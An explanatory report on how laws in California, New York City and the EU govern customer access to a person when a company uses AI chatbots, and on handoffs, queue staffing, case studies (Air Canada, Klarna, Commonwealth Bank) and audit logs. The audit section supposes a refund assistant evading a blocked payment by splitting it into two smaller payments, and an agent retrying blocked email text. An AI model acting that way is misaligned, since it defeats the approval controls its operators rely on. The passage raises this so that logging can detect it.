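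The company would have to let the customer reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, giving a voice command or choosing a menu item. It could not make her go through more automated stages or justify her request, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). If nobody were available or the queue were unreasonably long, the company would have to tell her how else to get help from a person, for instance by giving her a telephone number, or by letting her leave a message and telling her when to expect a reply. The proposal doesn't define "unreasonably long" in minutes.

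A business that provides neither the transfer nor the fallback would face a rebuttable presumption that it had engaged in a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice. The city would have to prove only that the route was missing, and the business would then have to show why its conduct was still fair. An inspector could build most of a case in a few minutes by opening the retailer's chat and finding no button. In California, a prosecutor who found no usable route could also act quickly, but a dispute about slow connections would depend on the company's methods.

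The proposal also makes it deceptive to advertise customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" send people to menus that don't address their questions, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers. This could apply to an assistant that has a working transfer button but keeps quoting last year's returns policy.

Companies would have to keep machine-readable records for at least three years. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) lists logs of every covered interaction, the disclosures at the start of each one, annual totals, and evidence of the alternatives customers received when they wanted a person. If all its customers lived in the city, the retailer would hold records of about 324,000 of the assistant's cases at a time, which would take up storage and could put customers' privacy at risk.

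Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later one, plus compensation for affected customers. These are small sums for a retailer unless the city counts each customer as a separate violation. According to National Law Review's *NYC’s UNCAP Act*, a pending bill would extend the city's existing method of counting multiple violations to unconscionable practices, so a practice reaching 100,000 consumers could in theory lead to penalties of $250 million or more. Another bill, the POWER Act, would let individuals and nonprofits sue.

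It is unsettled which companies the city can regulate. Infobae reports that the rule would not cover airlines and national banks because they are under federal jurisdiction. The National Law Review treats it as an open question whether federal law would pre-empt, or override, the rule for banks.

Sources also conflict on the timetable. Sundaram and the National Law Review give 19 November for the public hearing, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), dated 30 October, gives 18 December for both the hearing and the end of the comment period. The later date fits WilmerHale's article of 26 November, which still calls the rule a proposal and advises companies to comment before the city finalizes the text. The commissioner, Samuel Levine, has promised a transition period after the rule takes effect.

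### Access to a person in Europe

Article 50(1) does not give anyone a right to deal with a person. A retailer in Dublin could comply by telling every customer that they are dealing with an AI system, even if it gave them no way to reach a person.

The EU gives consumers who buy financial services at a distance a right to reach a person. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, a company that uses online tools such as chatbots must let consumers speak to a person if they ask before signing the contract. They can also ask afterwards in justified cases, and the person must speak the language in which they received the pre-contract information. Ireland has applied the rules since 3 July 2026. The directive sets no maximum waiting time, and "justified cases" leaves room for dispute about customers who already have the product and find something wrong with it, who most need help.

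This directive does not protect the coat buyer, because a coat is not a financial service. The Dutch consumer and data protection authorities have taken a wider view. In October 2025 they stated jointly that companies with customer service chatbots should always let people reach an employee, and that the chatbots should be recognisable as such and not give wrong, evasive or misleading answers. The statement is a good guide to what the two authorities will look for, but unlike AB 1609, it does not create a right with a deadline and a penalty.

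The two authorities also called for clear EU rules on chatbots. These would most likely go in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. The European Commission consulted the public on the act in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree to it, so the retailer has no duties under the act yet and can't know whether it will include a right to speak to a person.

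### A person to review the decision

A customer may want to talk to a person or to have a person reconsider a decision. AB 1609 and the New York proposal cover talking to a person. Other laws apply depending on how important the decision is, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known of these. If a company makes a decision solely by automated means, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person can generally obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The standard example is an automated loan refusal. A refused refund on a $240 coat is probably not significant enough, although a customer could argue that it affects her rights under the sales contract.

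Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also provides for human review of consequential decisions. Regulators there have yet to decide what the review must involve. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a hearing on 26 October asked whether "meaningful" review depends on its independence and quality or on whether the reviewer changes the outcome.

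The share of appeals that change the outcome would be a poor test of human review, just as a reviewer's rate of disagreement with the refund assistant is a poor measure of the errors she catches. A company could also raise that share by reversing good decisions. But appealed decisions contain more errors than ordinary ones, so a reviewer who never changes any deserves suspicion.

### Why Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake

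A company also has duties under ordinary private law, whether or not it has disclosed the AI. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

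He won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was inaccurate, that the airline had been careless about it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

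The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline either, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A retailer would have the same difficulty. Suppose Sophie tells a customer that a coat can be returned within 60 days, when the policy allows 30, and the customer returns it on day 45. The retailer can't defend itself by blaming the software. A notice that Sophie is an AI system probably wouldn't help much, since Moffatt's claim didn't depend on his thinking the chatbot was a person. A warning that Sophie's answers may be wrong might make it less reasonable to rely on them, but it would also make Sophie less useful.

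The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had given it no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning has still spread: New York's proposal would make explicit that a business cannot escape the city's consumer protection rules by blaming technology it used.

Moffatt could prove his case because he had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Most customers don't keep one, so the company they are complaining about has the only copy.

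### Objections to mandatory human access

Customers' preferences are the simplest argument for these laws, but the survey evidence is limited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. About 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes, and about 13% would wait 11 minutes or longer. If these answers are a fair guide, California's 15-minute limit is longer than most people would tolerate, and some will give up even when the company complies.

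A better argument comes from the problems chatbots fail to resolve. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports that New York City cited older research by the consultancy Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Newer systems may well do better, but the difference between the tasks still suggests that a route to a person is worth more when the facts are in dispute, as they are with the torn lining.

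Businesses object that deadlines could make service worse. InternetWorks, a trade group quoted in the committee's analysis, argued that California's time limits push staff to hurry instead of solving the problem. It also argued that telephone support can create security risks, such as sensitive information in recorded calls, and that secure online tools are safer when customers must prove their identity or share documents. In a June letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) similarly asked legislators to allow for careful handling of sensitive or complex situations.

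The enacted law answers part of this. It limits waiting times but not the length of a conversation, and a company that can't staff a busy afternoon can offer appointments for the next morning. A company with no telephone line doesn't have to open one. But an employee with a long queue will still feel pressure to finish the current call, so the objection about hurry has some force for companies that choose the 15-minute option and staff it thinly. The security objection is weaker, because a person on the telephone can send the customer a secure link for her documents instead of taking them down on a recorded line.

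InternetWorks also feared that the bill would discourage companies from offering AI assistants, because giving a chatbot to a few customers could trigger the duty to provide people for all of them. In the final text, the duty doesn't depend on having a chatbot, so a large company couldn't avoid it by switching its chatbot off. Providing people still costs money, though, and customers may pay some of that cost through higher prices.

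Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. This is a fair criticism of the part of the proposal about unhelpful answers, because companies and inspectors could read the same transcript differently. It applies less to the transfer button, because customers decide for themselves whether they still need help.

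Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that reaching a person will help if the person has to follow a script or lacks the authority to fix anything. Supporters of the New York rule reply that automated systems trap people in repetitive exchanges and obstruct refunds and corrections, and that businesses should be held accountable for this. That is a good reason to let customers leave the automated system, but it doesn't address Levitin's doubt about whether the person they reach can help.

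In its June letter, the Chamber asked California's legislators nearly the same question, whether any live representative would do or only one who could resolve the issue. The law as passed defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support for the company, and does not mention authority. The retailer could connect the coat buyer in four minutes to an employee who can see the refusal and agree that the photograph shows a faulty seam, but who cannot do anything about it. If the employee passes her to a supervisor, her wait counts towards the one-hour limit, but AB 1609 does not require the retailer to have a supervisor who can pay her.

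## What makes a customer's route to a person work?

A handoff, the transfer of a customer's case from the AI to a person, can meet California's 15-minute limit and still leave the coat buyer without her money. Something has to trigger the handoff. She then waits in a queue, and her messages and photograph have to reach the employee who answers. That employee needs the authority to pay her, and the result has to go back into the case record. Companies often judge these systems by their containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person. That rate doesn't show most of the ways a handoff can fail.

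### What should trigger a handoff?

The refund assistant should hand a case to a person when the customer asks for one, when it has repeatedly failed to solve the customer's problem, when the subject is sensitive, or when it isn't authorized to take the next action.

The simplest way for a customer to reach a person is to ask for one, but this can fail if the assistant has to interpret the request. A customer who writes "Can somebody look at my photo?" wants a person, but the assistant may reply with advice on taking photographs. A button is safer because ordinary software acts on it, so the assistant can't respond with another suggestion instead.

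Repeated failure is harder to detect because an assistant that wrongly classifies a question as answered won't record a failure. The software should therefore use measures that don't depend on the assistant's classification, such as elapsed minutes or a question asked twice. Salesforce says its Agentforce product can offer the customer a person after a fixed period without a resolution, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

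A keyword list for sensitive subjects will catch "funeral" but miss "it was for my mum, she won't need it now". Limits on authority are easy to check automatically, but the retailer may set them only for payments, as it did with the $200 approval rule. A second rule could send every disputed refusal over $100 to a person.

The assistant could also hand over cases when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* compares the cost of a wrong action with the cost of a person's labour, so the assistant should hand over a case if the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the labour cost. If a mistake costs $240 and an employee's time costs $6, the assistant should hand over any case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. However, most models in that study misjudged their own accuracy, and an assistant that puts its chance of error at 1% when it is really 10% would wrongly keep the case.

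### Do AI agents transfer the right cases?

Current tests check for needless transfers as well as missed ones. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into small programs of yes-or-no checks. These determine whether a conversation warranted a person and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with one, and the agent passes only if the two answers match. Telling the customer that someone will be in touch counts as connecting her, but giving her a telephone number or a link to a general support page doesn't.

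*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) scores an appropriate transfer as a separate outcome, so an agent isn't marked as failing when it passes on a case it couldn't settle. If the agent has no transfer tool, the scoring instructions accept an announcement such as "I'm connecting you with a representative" as a transfer. Both tests are based on the text of the conversation, so the retailer needs the queue records to learn whether anybody answered.

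*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. In its developers' own tests, the agent transferred more than 90% of the cases that needed a person (recall), and more than 90% of the cases it transferred did need one (precision).

Precision in a test may not carry over to real work. Suppose half the test conversations needed a person. With 90% precision and recall, the agent would also have transferred 10% of the conversations that didn't need one. If only 500 of the refund assistant's 9,000 monthly cases needed a person, the same transfer rates would produce 450 correct transfers and 850 needless ones. Precision would fall to 35%, the queue would fill with simple cases, and the assistant would fail to transfer 50 customers who needed a person.

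### How many people does the queue need?

Suppose that 1,200 customers a month, or about 40 a day, ask to speak to a person at the retailer. On the Monday after a sale, 120 ask, 20 of them in the busiest hour, and each conversation takes 12 minutes on average. That hour brings four hours of work. Four employees could keep up only if customers arrived at perfectly regular intervals and every conversation took exactly 12 minutes. Since neither happens, the queue would keep growing.

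Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, named after A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. Let *a* be the workload in hours per hour (here 4), *c* the number of staff and *s* the average conversation time. The chance that a customer has to wait at all is

*C* = *X* / (*X* + *Y*)

where *X* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and *Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c* − 1)!. The chance that she waits longer than a time *t* is

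*C* × e^(−(*c* − *a*) × *t* / *s*)

With five staff, *X* is 42.7 and *Y* is 34.3, so *C* is 0.55. The chance of waiting more than 15 minutes is 0.55 × e^(−1.25), or about 16%.

| Staff | Customers who have to wait | Average wait, all customers | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 6.7 minutes | 16% |
| 6 | 28% | 1.7 minutes | 2% |
| 7 | 14% | 0.5 minutes | 0.3% |

One extra employee in the busiest hour makes most of the difference. The average wait with five staff looks acceptable, so a manager who saw only the average might not realise that about one customer in six waited more than 15 minutes.

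The formula assumes that customers arrive at random, that conversation lengths vary widely, that the peak lasts long enough for the queue to settle, and that nobody gives up. Some customers do give up, which shortens the wait for everyone behind them and makes the figures look better. The formula also assumes that each employee serves one customer at a time, which suits telephone calls better than chat.

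A customer can also lose her place when she closes the chat window, or give up because she doesn't know how long the wait will be. The retailer can prevent both by showing an estimated wait and offering to call her back.

### From the queue to a changed outcome

An employee who takes over the case needs the customer's own messages and photograph, the order data, and the decision and the reason for it, as well as the assistant's summary. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, customers can move from the chatbot to a human agent in the same chat window, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), so they don't have to start again somewhere else.

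Poor transfers annoy customers and lengthen the queue. If each employee spends two extra minutes asking for the order number and photograph again, the average conversation takes 14 minutes. The share of customers waiting more than 15 minutes then rises from 16% to 59% with five staff, and from 2% to 11% with six. A queue would not reach these long-run figures in a single busy hour, but they show that five staff have little spare capacity.

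The employee must then be able to fix the customer's problem. The retailer could let him reverse refusals of up to $300 and correct wrong order data, and have a supervisor on the same shift handle larger amounts. If he can't help, the customer will probably call again. If five of the 20 customers in the busiest hour needed a second conversation, five hours of work would arrive every hour, and five staff would never catch up. An employee may also have the authority to help but avoid using it, for instance because his bonus depends on paying few refunds.

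Suppose an employee agrees that a customer's coat had a faulty seam and refunds her $240 through the payment system. If the claim is still marked "refused" in the case record, the assistant will tell her the next day that she isn't getting a refund. The manager won't be able to count the reversal or look for other coats with the same fault. The software can prevent this by requiring the employee to enter the new outcome and his reason before closing the case.

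### How customers react to disclosure and handoff

An early field experiment suggested that customers would shun a machine once they knew it was one. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut its purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic.

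The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, which is far more common now. The customers studied were also answering a sales call and could lose interest without consequence, whereas the coat buyer has a reason to keep talking because she wants her money back. Late disclosure also weakened the effect, but the EU's AI Act requires disclosure by the first interaction.

More recently, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported an August 2024 field experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, which owns Taobao. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standardised chats. They took over when it failed, and handled all other chats themselves. The other workers handled every chat without the agent.

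When workers had the agent, ratings for the standardised chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within seven days about the same issue did not change significantly in the main analysis, but it rose in an hour-by-hour version. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from those customers less often.

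Wang and colleagues then grouped 11,069 chats that began with the agent by how a person became involved, and compared each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
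| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| No person took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The lengths here differ from the paper's because the paper reports coefficients on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages, which gives a fall of 64.6% for the last row.

Human workers did well when they took over chats after technical failures, though those chats ran longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers, whose chats usually reached them late. Workers sent these customers fewer messages (8.9 on average, against about 10 after technical failures) and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the conversation was beyond repair.

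That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. The experiment assigned workers at random, not types of handoff. The matched chats had similar customers and issues, but nobody selected them for frustration, and some of the angry customers would have been angry with a person too. Pay for the standardised chats also depended on how many a worker completed, with no bonus for quality, so workers had little reason to spend time on a difficult customer. Only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating. The agent dates from 2024, and a current one might fail less often.

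Other field studies that Wang and colleagues summarise also found that results depend on the task. In one, a voice AI system reduced complaints in some cases, but customers asked for people more often when it misheard them. In another, AI assistance in online chat sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some conversations, but did poorly when the company had to make up for an earlier failure. The coat buyer is complaining about such a failure, so a retailer would do well to offer her a person when she first disputes the refusal, rather than wait for the software to detect that she is angry.

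### Why a high containment rate can be bad news

A customer who got her refund and a customer who gave up both raise the containment rate, since neither reached a person. Suppose the retailer moves its "talk to a person" button from the first screen to a page behind three menus. Each month, 1,200 of the assistant's 9,000 customers still ask for a person, by pressing the button or typing the request, but fewer of them reach one.

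| | Button on the first screen | Button behind three menus |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who reach a person | 1,140 | 480 |
| Containment rate | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Requests for a person that the retailer honoured | 95% | 40% |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | 900 | 1,260 |
| Outcomes changed by a person | 57 | 24 |

The containment rate rises by about seven percentage points, although the assistant solves no additional problems. Of the customers who asked for a person, 720 didn't reach one, including 33 whose outcome would have changed if they had.

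High containment doesn't always mean trouble. In the Alibaba experiment, customers whose chats stayed with the AI came back about as often as similar customers who had dealt with a person. But about 43% of all chats in the study led to a repeat contact, so a company that counts every contained chat as solved will greatly overestimate how many problems it has solved.

The other measures in the table are more useful if the retailer defines them carefully. Requests honoured should include requests typed in ordinary words, because hiding the button also reduces how often people press it. A request counts as not honoured if the customer leaves the queue before anyone answers. The retailer should measure the time to reach a person from when the customer asks, not from when she joins the queue. It should report the share of customers who wait beyond the limit as well as the average wait.

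To measure repeat contacts, the retailer can use Alibaba's definition, which is the same customer raising the same issue within seven days, and apply it across every channel. If it doesn't combine channels, a customer who abandons the chat and telephones the next morning looks like two separate people. This measure misses customers who gave up for good, so somebody also has to read a random sample of the chats that never reached a person and judge whether each one solved the customer's problem.

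The number of outcomes changed by a person is the hardest figure to interpret. A low number could mean that the assistant is usually right or that employees aren't allowed to overrule it. The manager can tell which by having someone review a sample of the unchanged cases.

The logs required under New York City's proposed rule would supply much of this data. According to PYMNTS, they would have to show whether the customer was offered a transfer in each interaction, whether the customer used it and what happened next.

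### How suppliers' charges affect transfers

A supplier that is paid only for conversations the assistant finishes without a person loses its fee whenever a customer is handed to one, and it may also decide when the assistant offers a handoff. On 18 May 2026, the customer service software company Zendesk began counting conversations that an AI system started and a person finished as a separate category. PYMNTS states in its article summary that Zendesk no longer charges for these conversations, but in the body it states only that Zendesk charges for them "accordingly", so a buyer should check the contract.

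Suppose the refund assistant's supplier charges $1 for each conversation the assistant finishes alone and nothing for the rest. If a change in the handoff trigger sent 500 more customers a month to people, the supplier would lose $500 in fees. The retailer would save that $500 but spend $3,000 on 100 more hours of staff time at $30 an hour. The saving offsets only a sixth of the staff cost, so the retailer has a stronger reason than the supplier to keep customers away from its staff.

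The definition of a finished conversation matters more than the price. If the definition includes customers who stop typing, the retailer pays the supplier for people who gave up. Under a better contract, the supplier would charge nothing when a customer asked for a person and didn't reach one, or came back within seven days about the same issue. The retailer would also set the triggers.

### What happened at Klarna

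Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service total. Klarna compared the work to that of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". CX Dive reported that customers would now always be able to speak to a person.

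Siemiatkowski had told CBS News that the 700 were outsourced workers and that Klarna employed no customer service agents itself, though press accounts often describe the new arrangement as rehiring staff whom AI had replaced. It was a pilot with freelance agents who log in when needed. It had two agents at the time, according to Bloomberg's report as relayed by Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it would otherwise continue its policy of not replacing employees who leave. In early 2026 Siemiatkowski still expected the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

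The AI assistant kept its two-thirds share of inquiries throughout. Klarna also claimed that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. That is hard to reconcile with lower quality unless the two statements concern different customers or different kinds of problem. All these figures come from Klarna. The company's statements show that its chief executive changed his public position, but not how many customers had failed to get help or whether the pilot helped them.

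### Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia began using an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs.

According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced call volumes, but union members reported that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

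In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The bank has admitted that it was wrong to call the jobs redundant. It remains unclear how far calls rose and whether the bot had anything to do with it, because the accounts from the union and the bank contain no call figures. Robbie (2025) reported in *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’* that the tribunal criticised the bank's openness that October, but this concerned a separate round of 283 job cuts and the movement of work to India.

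A bot that passes callers to specialists may shorten calls, but people still have to answer them. A small misjudgement about staffing matters because, in the queueing example, removing one of six employees in the busiest hour raises the share of customers waiting more than 15 minutes from 2% to 16%. If the union is right about the overtime and the team leaders answering phones, managers could have looked for these signs before announcing the cuts.

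The bank kept automating. In July 2026 Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that an outsourcing company had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. It added that the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. According to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*, the bank itself reported that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May "were resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". Because "resolved" is not defined, that figure could include customers who left the chat and phoned instead.

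## What must be recorded so that an auditor can check a case directly?

Commonwealth Bank could show an auditor what it means by "resolved" by opening the records of individual chats, if those records contain the right facts. To check a single refund directly, an auditor likewise needs a record that software made at the time, with every fact that the retailer's rules depend on. Otherwise, she has to rely on later accounts from the staff or the assistant.

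### Five questions

Nian and colleagues divide an audit's verdict into five parts, each of which answers a different question and needs its own evidence.

| Auditor's question | Name of the dimension | Evidence in a refund case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The payment, its amount and the account that received it |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs |
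| Did it comply? | Policy checkability | Every field that the rule depends on |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the payment back to whoever set it off |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | Protection against unnoticed changes |

A log can mention every action and still omit the details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that are recorded, separately from fidelity, the average share of necessary details kept for each recorded action. Suppose a refund involves five relevant actions, and an auditor needs five details to reconstruct each one: who acted, what they sent to the tool, what came back, when, and whether a rule allowed it. A log that records all five actions but keeps only the actor and the time for each has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. An auditor could see that the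 assistant called the payment system at 10:41, but not how much it paid or to whom.

Their example of missing context is an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without those facts, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the policy. Worse, if the payment system blocked a $260 refund for lack of approval, the refund assistant could make two payments of $130, each of which would look unremarkable by itself.

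Whether an auditor can trust the record affects all the other questions, because an altered record can lead to false answers. Techniques such as hash chains and digital signatures make alterations detectable, but they protect only what the record contains.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a tested method. Nian and colleagues have not used it for a complete audit of a working system or formally proved that five dimensions are enough. Their evidence that the gaps are common is indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects with their own software and found 617 security faults, which suggests careless engineering but doesn't measure how many audit fields were missing.

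### The record of one refund

Suppose a customer returns a $260 pair of boots with a split sole. The retailer requires prior approval for refunds over $200. A full record of case R-48213 might look like this.

| Time on 14 April | Who or what acted | Contents of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Customer | Message and two photographs |
| 10:02:12 | Case system | Model version 4.2, instructions version 31, returns policy of 1 March, approval rule version 3 |
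| 10:02:14 | Refund assistant | Order lookup. Sent: order number. Received: boots, $260, delivered 2 April, card ending 4471 |
| 10:02:17 | Refund assistant | Reading of the photographs: sole split at the seam. Decision: full refund under clause 6 |
| 10:02:19 | Refund assistant | Payment attempt. Sent: $260 to card ending 4471. Received: blocked, no approval |
| 10:02:20 | Case system | Request for approval, sent to the supervisors' queue |
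| 10:41:07 | Supervisor, employee 117 | Approval of $260 to card ending 4471 |
| 10:41:09 | Refund assistant | Second payment attempt, same amount and card. Received: paid, reference P-9920 |
| 10:41:12 | Refund assistant | Email to the customer, full text |
| 10:41:13 | Case system | Outcome: $260 refunded, case closed |

Every entry carries the case number, so the auditor can collect all ten with one search.

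The record holds both the assistant's query to the order system and what the system returned. If somebody corrects the delivery date next week, the auditor will still need the date the assistant had. For the same reason, the record must give specific versions. An entry that reads "current returns policy" will refer to a different document once the policy changes. The retailer must also keep the old documents.

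The blocked attempt shows that the control worked on this occasion. If the log recorded only successful payments, the refund would look quicker and simpler than it was, and an auditor would have no evidence of the block.

### Checking the approval rule

To check the rule, the auditor's software adds up the payments in each case. If the total is over $200, it looks for an approval of at least that amount by someone authorized to give it, and checks that the approval came before the payment. For the boots, the supervisor approved $260 at 10:41:07 and the payment went through two seconds later, so the refund complied. Because the software adds up payments by case, it would also catch a refund that the assistant had split into two.

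Suppose the retailer paid 400 refunds over $200 in a month. A person approved 390 of them beforehand, but a fault in the block let the other ten through. Supervisors approved six of these afterwards, and nobody approved the remaining four. An auditor's findings depend on what the record contains.

| Record | Complied | Broke the rule | Cannot be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 390 | 10 | 0 |
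| Times of approval missing | 0 | 4 | 396 |
| Approval field missing | 0 | 0 | 400 |

If the record is complete, software can check all 400 refunds, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a random sample, which could easily miss all ten violations. But she can't check the rule for any refund it applies to if the approval field has been deleted.

Nian and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let *R* be the set of fields that the record preserves about all the steps that could bear on the rule. The rule is decidable only if

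*F* ⊆ *R*

which means that every field in *F* is also in *R*. If one necessary field is missing from every relevant entry, the condition fails. The outcome is then "undecidable", which they keep apart from "comply" and "violate".

They admit that the result is not deep and follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. It matters because the condition doesn't depend on how many events are recorded. The retailer could log ten times as much about each refund, including every word the assistant produced, and still be unable to check any of the 400.

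Taken literally, the definition is stricter than an auditor would be. It makes the rule undecidable for an $80 refund with no approval field, although the amount alone shows that it needed no approval. It also makes the rule undecidable for the four refunds that nobody approved if only the approval times are missing. An auditor can ignore these technicalities, but she still can't check the refunds that somebody may have approved in time.

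An empty field is different from a missing one. If the software writes "approver: none" whenever a refund goes out without approval, an auditor can count the violations. If it creates an entry only when somebody approves, the auditor can't tell an unapproved refund from a lost entry. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a case, such as a retry that either never happened or wasn't recorded. They suggest explicitly marking when each phase begins and ends, but regard the measurement problem as unsolved.

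Nobody can recover the field later from the remaining entries. An auditor would have to rely on the supervisor remembering that she approved the boots, or on the approval queue having kept its own log, and may have neither.

### Working back from the rules to the fields

The retailer can avoid this by listing its rules before it designs the log, and writing down what each one needs.

| Rule | Fields the record needs |
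|---|---|
| Refunds over $200 need prior approval | Amount paid, amount approved, approver, both times |
| Refunds go to the account that paid, unless a person agrees otherwise | Account that paid, account refunded, approver of any change |
| Every refusal email cites a clause of the policy | Text of the email, clause, policy version |
| A customer who asks for a person gets one | Time of the request, time someone answered, time the customer left |

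It should then invent a few cases that break each rule and run the checks on them before launch. If a check doesn't find the invented violation, a field is probably missing or the software is writing it in the wrong place.

Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of rules that an auditor can check from the record. If the retailer has 20 rules and the record is sufficient to check 17, the share is 85%. They don't say how high the share should be. The percentage also counts every rule equally, even though one of the three that can't be checked could be the rule against sending refunds to strangers' accounts.

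Many rules will never fit this scheme. "Refund faulty goods", for example, depends on whether the boots were faulty, which software cannot establish from any recorded field. Nian and colleagues limit their claims to rules that software can check, and exclude judgements such as whether a message could identify a customer. An auditor can confirm from the record that a supervisor approved the refund before the payment. To find out whether the supervisor was right, someone has to look at the photographs the assistant received, which the record keeps.

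### Did the agent act, or the employee?

The payment system's own log records whose credentials the assistant used. If the retailer lets the assistant sign in through an employee's account, the log will show that the employee refunded the boots, and an investigator can't tell whether the employee or the assistant made the mistake. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, reports that services often log agents' actions this way today.

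The paper recommends that agents act "on behalf of" a user and stay identifiable as agents. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a refund for her, delegation could work like this:

1. The employee signs in with her own account and permits the assistant to do a limited task, such as paying refunds of up to $300 that afternoon.
2. An authorisation server gives the assistant a credential that names both of them and contains the limits.
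3. The assistant presents the credential to a gateway in front of the payment system, which checks whether the retailer's rules allow the payment.
4. The gateway logs the payment under both identities.

In the JSON Web Token, a common format for such credentials, a field called "act", short for actor, can identify the agent.

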